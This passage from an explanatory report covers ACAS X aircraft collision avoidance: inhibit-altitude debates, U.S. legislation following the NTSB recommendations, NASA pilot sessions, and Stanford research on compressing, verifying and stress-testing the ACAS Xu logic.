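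One of those limits is the inhibit altitude, the height below which a system withholds advisories. TCAS II stops issuing RAs at about 900 feet during descent, and an arriving airliner half a mile from the airport is far below that. The current version of Xa has the same inhibit altitude, so replacing TCAS II with it would not have removed that limit.

The NTSB issued 50 recommendations in January 2026. *Side-by-Side Comparison of Aviation Safety Bills* (Davis, 2026) links recommendations A-26-36 and A-26-57 to finishing the Xr standard, and A-26-34 to lowering Xa's inhibit altitudes. Some recommendations went to RTCA, whose president noted that an independent standards organisation need not reply, but promised a prompt response and pointed to the status of Xr.

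Congress took up the recommendations in two competing bills. The Senate's ROTOR Act, which passed in December 2025, centred on ADS-B In, equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts. For ACAS X it asked the FAA only for an action plan. The House's ALERT Act, passed in April 2026, went much further. Under U.S. House of Representatives' *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), the FAA would have to:

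- evaluate lower inhibit altitudes for Xa within 180 days
- write a rule requiring Xa on aircraft that must now carry TCAS, with a deadline no later than the end of 2031, which the FAA could extend by up to two years
- get the Xr standard published by the end of 2026, then write a rule requiring Xr on helicopters and vertical take-off aircraft in the airspace around the busiest airports

The timetable for Xa looks tight. The bill gives the FAA up to 32 months to propose the rule and another year to make it final. If the bill had become law at the end of 2026, the final rule could have come as late as August 2030, leaving airlines 16 months to refit their fleets before the basic deadline. The bill also requires the rulemaking committee to study whether Xa can use the boxes and antennas already on aircraft. RTCA describes Xa as a drop-in replacement for TCAS II, but the cost of a mandate depends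 heavily on whether that is true of each aircraft type.

The Xr rule would cover only non-military aircraft, so it would not have applied to the Black Hawk. The bill deals with military aircraft separately.

Negotiators announced a compromise on 7 December 2026 under the ROTOR name. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that it would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on aircraft that must already broadcast their positions. On ACAS X, Walsh mentions only an FAA plan to advance the technology, which is closer to the Senate's version than to the House's mandates. Neither chamber had voted on the compromise yet. ABC News (2026) reported that it would probably be part of a year-end package, with a vote likely the same week.

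ADS-B In can show pilots where other aircraft are and warn them about traffic, but it does not tell them to climb or descend, so it is not a substitute for ACAS X. NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy has said that ADS-B In would have prevented the Washington collision if both aircraft had carried it, because the pilots would have had accurate information sooner. A mandate for ADS-B In could therefore improve safety without much changing the market for Xa.

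### How low should Xa give instructions?

The committee took up the inhibit altitudes in June 2025, when Rockey Stone of the NTSB proposed a paper on lowering them. Neal Suchy of the FAA supported the discussion, but said that the committee had reconfirmed the existing limits when it wrote the Xa standard and that any change would need substantial work on how pilots respond. The committee agreed to produce an internal report by June 2026, on condition that nuisance alerts stay at an acceptable level. That report was not on RTCA's June agenda either.

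The proposal that NASA put to pilots would lower the limit for RAs from 900 to 500 feet on approach and from 1,100 to 400 feet on departure. For an airliner descending at 760 feet per minute, the rate in NASA's example, the change would add about 32 seconds of protection to each landing.

*Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* (Rorie and Sadler, 2026) describes five online sessions in which 12 airline and business jet pilots talked through 11 scenarios. In one pair of scenarios, an airliner descends towards an aircraft flying at 500 feet. Under the current limits, the crew gets only a TA, at 990 feet. Under the proposed limits, the crew gets a TA at 1,000 feet and then an instruction to climb at 750 feet.

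All 12 pilots wanted the limits changed, provided nuisance alerts did not rise drastically, and all said they would follow the RAs in the scenarios. Of the 11 who suggested a figure for approach, seven chose 500 feet. Answers for departure varied more, with four choosing 500 feet and three choosing 200. On approach, the pilots rated their workload about 7 to 8% higher under the proposed limits, but considered that acceptable if the threat was real. Most put the lowest practical limit between 200 and 500 feet, because a crew needs time and room to manoeuvre, and breaking off a landing below 200 feet would add a lot of work.

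Pilots in the sessions also said that the present display does not make it obvious that the system gives only TAs below the inhibit altitude. Because pilots are trained not to manoeuvre on a TA alone, a crew whose RA disappears as the aircraft descends through the limit may conclude that the danger has passed. The pilots suggested a clearer display, better training, and keeping an RA active once it has begun, all of which would address this without lowering the minimum altitude for new RAs.

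Nuisance alerts are the main argument against lower limits. Aircraft near airports routinely pass close to one another, and an unnecessary instruction to climb just before touchdown distracts the crew and may make them abandon a safe landing. The pilots feared that repeated false alarms would reduce trust in the system at every altitude, an outcome described in one comment as "a disaster". Xa alerts less often than TCAS II, so somewhat lower limits may be acceptable, but results from higher altitudes cannot show how often it would alert in the last few hundred feet.

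NASA's sessions cannot settle this, because every scenario involved a genuine threat and the pilots never had to weigh a useful RA against a false one. The researchers presented the exercise as a response to the Washington collision, which probably made the pilots more favourable to low-altitude alerts, and they recruited whoever was conveniently available. The scenarios were illustrations and did not run the Xa logic. The results are good evidence that pilots want protection from a real collision threat near the ground, but little evidence of how many false alarms they would tolerate in exchange. The pilots asked for large-scale simulations of the alert rate and for simulator trials.

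The House bill would have required the FAA to weigh the same trade-off and consider the NTSB's simulations of lower limits. An earlier draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act* (2026), required an evaluation only of whether lower limits were feasible, while the version that passed covers their hazards and safety benefits. The FAA would not have had to start changing the standard until after the final rule on Xa. Even if the evaluation had found within six months that lower limits were safe, the FAA could have waited about three years to start work on them, and aircraft would have had until the end of 2033 to receive the upgrade.

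## What has the Stanford laboratory contributed, and what does it do now?

Kochenderfer and his colleagues developed the table-based logic of ACAS X at MIT Lincoln Laboratory before he moved to Stanford. The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL) has mostly worked on two resulting problems, fitting a very large table into an aircraft's computer and finding the rare encounters in which an optimised system still fails.

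### From Lincoln Laboratory to Stanford

Mykel Kochenderfer worked at Lincoln Laboratory from 2006 to 2013, according to *Dr. Mykel Kochenderfer*, a biography on LLx, an online course site. There he was the lead author of several 2008 papers on the encounter models that analysts later used to test ACAS X. He then wrote the 2010 report on optimised logic with three co-authors for the FAA's TCAS office. They aimed only to connect collision avoidance to existing research on decisions under uncertainty, and they demonstrated the idea on a simplified problem. They also foresaw that certification could be difficult, because engineers might not be able to read the resulting logic and the safety community would have to trust the method that produced it. The 2011 report by Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos set out the approach that ACAS X inherited.

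Others had worked on similar ideas. Katz and colleagues trace the probabilistic approach to research in the 2000s, including a 2004 report by Winder and Kuchar that applied Markov decision processes to hazard alerts.

Kochenderfer's biographies differ in how much credit they give him for ACAS X. Stanford HAI's *Mykel Kochenderfer* describes his Lincoln Laboratory work as leading to the creation of the ACAS X international standard. His Stanford University profile says only that his early work led to the establishment of the ACAS X programme. The profile fits the history better, because several organisations spent years on development between the early reports and the first standard in 2018. Katz and colleagues credit Neal Suchy, the FAA's programme manager, with funding all four versions, and write that without him ACAS X "could not have moved from concept to an operational system".

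Kochenderfer moved to Stanford in 2013, he recalls in *Mykel Kochenderfer*, an interview from the University of Edinburgh School of Informatics. SISL probably began between then and October 2015, when a biography published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2015) named him as its director. His first three doctoral students graduated in 2016.

The most direct link between Kochenderfer's Stanford years and ACAS X is the table that ACAS Xu uses to coordinate turns between two aircraft. Katz and colleagues cite two papers for this table, from 2016 and 2018, by Tompa, Wulfe, Kochenderfer and Michael Owen of Lincoln Laboratory.

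### Compressing the Xu table

The ACAS Xu table for turn advisories was too large for existing avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the original calculation produced hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers had already reduced the table by a factor of 180 by removing grid points where the values changed smoothly. That left 120 million states with five scores each, or more than 2 gigabytes. A modern computer can hold that easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the team wanted something that would run on older equipment and judged that anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

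Simpler methods did not work well enough. Storing repeated blocks of values only once had worked for the smaller Xa table, but not for this one. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes, which sort states by a series of threshold tests, still gave the wrong advisory in more than 6% of states.

The team turned to a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer changes the parameters until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The network's inputs were the seven quantities that describe an encounter, and its outputs were the scores for the five advisories: no alert, or a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Instead of 600 million scores, the aircraft would store about 600,000 parameters, which take up 2.4 megabytes.

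When two advisories have nearly equal scores, even a tiny error in the network's scores can swap them and send the aircraft the other way. The team therefore trained the network with a heavier penalty for errors that made the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better. This raised the share of the table's turn advisories that the network reproduced from 72–74% with ordinary training to 90–94%. Across all states, the network trained with the uneven penalty disagreed with the table in about 2%.

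The network was 50 times slower than looking up the table, which matters when the system may have to assess 30 intruders within a second. Julian and colleagues therefore replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine countdown values and five previous advisories. Only one has to run for any given state, so the calculation became slightly faster than looking up the table.

At first, the small networks were less safe than the table. One reason was an abrupt jump in the scores, caused by a penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft were still due to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. Networks represent smooth functions best, and training them to fit the jump made them less accurate elsewhere. The team removed the penalty from the training data and had the system calculate it separately in flight.

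The uneven training penalty had also caused trouble. It exaggerated the gap between the best advisory and the next best, so the online costs that ACAS X adds during flight could no longer change the decision as intended. The team retrained the networks to match the table's choices after the online costs. These are the results from 10 million simulated encounters, where a split alert is one that stops and then starts again:

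| | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 67% | 2.70% | 9.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1.85 | 57% | 4.75% | 7.0% |
| Without the jump in scores | 1.56 | 61% | 4.35% | 7.5% |
| Also trained with online costs | 1.45 | 65% | 3.14% | 8.0% |

The final networks had about 1% fewer NMACs than the table, which could be chance, and 16% more reversals. Shrinking the table a thousandfold by replacing it with networks therefore reduced average performance only slightly. The networks did better in some encounters, probably because their outputs vary smoothly between grid points, while the table in this test used the value at the nearest point.

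The published ACAS X standards specify numerical tables, not a neural network. In 2025, Katz and colleagues described neural networks only as a form of compression that researchers had explored. People often mistakenly think ACAS X itself runs on a neural network, probably because computer science papers call the experimental networks "ACAS Xu".

### Proving that a network is safe

Even 10 million simulations leave most possible situations untested, and a network can behave oddly in a small region that no simulation reaches. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill, Julian and Kochenderfer therefore used the 45 networks as the case study for a verification tool, *Reluplex* (2017). Each unit outputs the greater of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network is a set of linear equations with many on-off switches. The tool can search these for an input that breaks a stated rule, and if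 it finishes without finding one, no such input exists. One rule was that the network should advise a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left.

Rules like this cover one decision at a time, and a series of reasonable decisions can still end in a collision. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, added the movement of the aircraft. Their method works as follows:

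1. Divide all possible situations into small cells, and start with those in which an intruder first comes within range.
2. Use a verification tool to find every advisory that the network could give anywhere in each cell.
3. Calculate every cell that the aircraft could reach one second later under any of those advisories.
4. Repeat from the new cells until one of them contains an NMAC, or until the set of reachable cells stops changing.

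If the set stops changing and contains no NMAC, no encounter that fits the assumptions can end in one. The method conservatively treats an advisory that is possible somewhere in a cell as possible everywhere in it, so a failed proof does not show that the network is unsafe.

Parts of ACAS X were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified systems inspired by early versions of Xa and Xu. For the vertical system, they proved that the aircraft would always be at least 390 feet apart vertically when horizontal separation was lost, assuming an intruder in level flight and a pilot who responds at once. The proof still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not when it differed by 6.

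The proof failed when the pilot's response was delayed by three seconds. A pilot still following an old advisory could pass through the intruder's altitude, causing the network to reverse its advice, and this could happen repeatedly. Forbidding a second reversal, as the developers of ACAS Xa had already done, solved the problem.

The system for turns was harder to verify. The proof took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time, even with the ownship's speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder flying straight at a fixed 185. Under those conditions the networks kept the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart. The proof failed under small variations in turn rate until Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to alert more readily. They could not prove safety when the aircraft had equal speeds, or when position measurements could be wrong by up to 5%. An intruder as fast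 and agile as the ownship could in principle chase it into an NMAC, and a proof has to cover that case, however unlikely.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tested the original 45 networks over their full range of speeds. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to advisories and an intruder flying straight, so any NMAC would be caused by the system. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid and worked backwards from NMACs to see whether any ordinary starting situation could lead to one. They usually found one within a minute, and the NMACs still occurred when they replayed the encounters without rounding.

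Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. In one, the ownship was already moving clear when the network turned it back into the intruder's path. The average risk ratio can be good even when the system causes some NMACs in this way. In another failure, the advice switched from a left turn to a right turn seconds before the NMAC, just as the intruder passed directly behind the ownship and its bearing value jumped from −180 to +180 degrees.

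These results do not contradict the 2019 proof. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded version of the original networks safe at the fixed speeds Julian and Kochenderfer used, in about a minute. They proved safety over a range of speeds only when the ownship flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than an airliner. Failures were also rare, averaging 17 in 1.5 million random simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude.

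Bak and Tran's findings are a strong argument against putting those networks on an aircraft, but they have little bearing on the published Xu standard, which uses a table. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the early table they were compressed from, so their findings don't show how many of the faults came from compression.

The networks became one of the most popular tests for verification tools, according to Bak and Tran. They are small enough to analyse thoroughly, and whether they are safe matters in practice. Katz and colleagues credit this early work with helping to start the field of neural network verification. So far, the compression research has probably influenced computer science more than aircraft equipment.

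### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures in the complete system, including the pilots, and can be used without knowing how the system works inside. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied it to prototypes of Xa in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. They came from NASA, APL, Lincoln Laboratory, Stanford and a Norwegian university, so SISL shares credit for the work.

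The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and gradually learns which actions score well. Here the program plays the opponent of ACAS X. It controls the random parts of a simulated encounter, mainly how the pilots fly when they are not following an advisory, and tries to bring about an NMAC. But almost any system fails if a pilot does something wild enough, so the program also has to keep the pilots' behaviour plausible. The score for an encounter is

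Σ log p(x) + B if it ends in an NMAC, or Σ log p(x) − d if it does not

Here p(x) is the probability of each second's random behaviour, B is a bonus, and d is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among encounters that end in an NMAC, the most likely one scores highest. The program uses the miss distance to measure its progress towards finding an NMAC.

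The FAA supplied the prototype as a finished program whose internal state the researchers could not read. They therefore had the search choose the seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search can return to a promising moment and continue differently from there.

A differential form of the method runs two simulations side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS II. It rewards an NMAC in the first and penalises one in the second, which steers the search towards encounters that only TCAS II resolves. The researchers also ran the reverse search, for encounters that only ACAS X resolves.

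| Search | Starting situations searched | Situations in which it found an NMAC |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS II does not | 2,700 | 10 |
| TCAS II fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 22 |

The researchers chose starting situations that were likely to be dangerous, and the search was designed to make them worse, so these results are not failure rates. The two differential searches are easier to compare because they used the same settings. Their results suggest that ACAS X has fewer weaknesses of its own than TCAS II, which agrees with the ordinary simulations. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found no NMACs.

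Many of the two-aircraft failures combined several unlucky events. In some, the aircraft crossed altitudes during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so a pilot told to climb started from below the intruder. Where only ACAS X failed, an aircraft was often climbing or descending very fast, sometimes while turning. TCAS II resolved some of these encounters by alerting earlier. ACAS X tends to alert later, which leaves less time when the aircraft are closing quickly. Where only TCAS II failed, it had often reversed its advice at a bad moment.

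The most useful finding concerned encounters between three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so one aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally that aircraft stays level while the others climb or descend around it. In a few encounters, all three received conflicting messages and the system gave them all the same vertical speed, which did not move them further apart.

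Lee and colleagues reported their results to the ACAS X team, but they do not attribute any particular design change to the method. The team already knew about the three-aircraft problem, and the developers of both ACAS X and TCAS were working on it. As documented, the method did more to identify the remaining risks than to fix them.

### The laboratory today

SISL still works with Lincoln Laboratory. Three Stanford researchers and three from Lincoln Laboratory wrote an October 2025 review of collision avoidance (Katz et al.), which the FAA supported through an Air Force contract. Stanford University's *Our People* lists two of the Stanford researchers, Sydney Katz and Robert Moss, as postdoctoral scholars.

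Some of the ties are personal. Kochenderfer's LLx biography lists him as a current consultant to Lincoln Laboratory, but it is undated and probably several years old. Moss co-wrote a 2019 paper on Xu with Owen of Lincoln Laboratory. Dylan Asmar, who wrote a 2013 report with Kochenderfer, was one of the review's Lincoln Laboratory authors.

The laboratory's recent work goes well beyond ACAS X. In 2023, Kochenderfer and his co-authors published a dataset for training camera-based systems to detect other aircraft. He, Katz, Moss and Anthony Corso also wrote *Algorithms for Validation* (2026), a textbook on testing safety-critical systems. Researchers have applied adaptive stress testing to self-driving cars and to language models, where it searches for prompts that produce unsafe answers. Schmidt Sciences' *Mykel Kochenderfer* describes a grant for his project on language model safety.

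SISL has no visible formal role in writing the standards. The minutes of the joint committee's June 2025 meeting list nobody as representing Stanford, though they give no affiliation for some attendees. This is only one meeting, and SISL could still influence the committee through published research and through colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory, which did send people. However, joint papers and shared staff do not show that SISL decides what goes into a standard.
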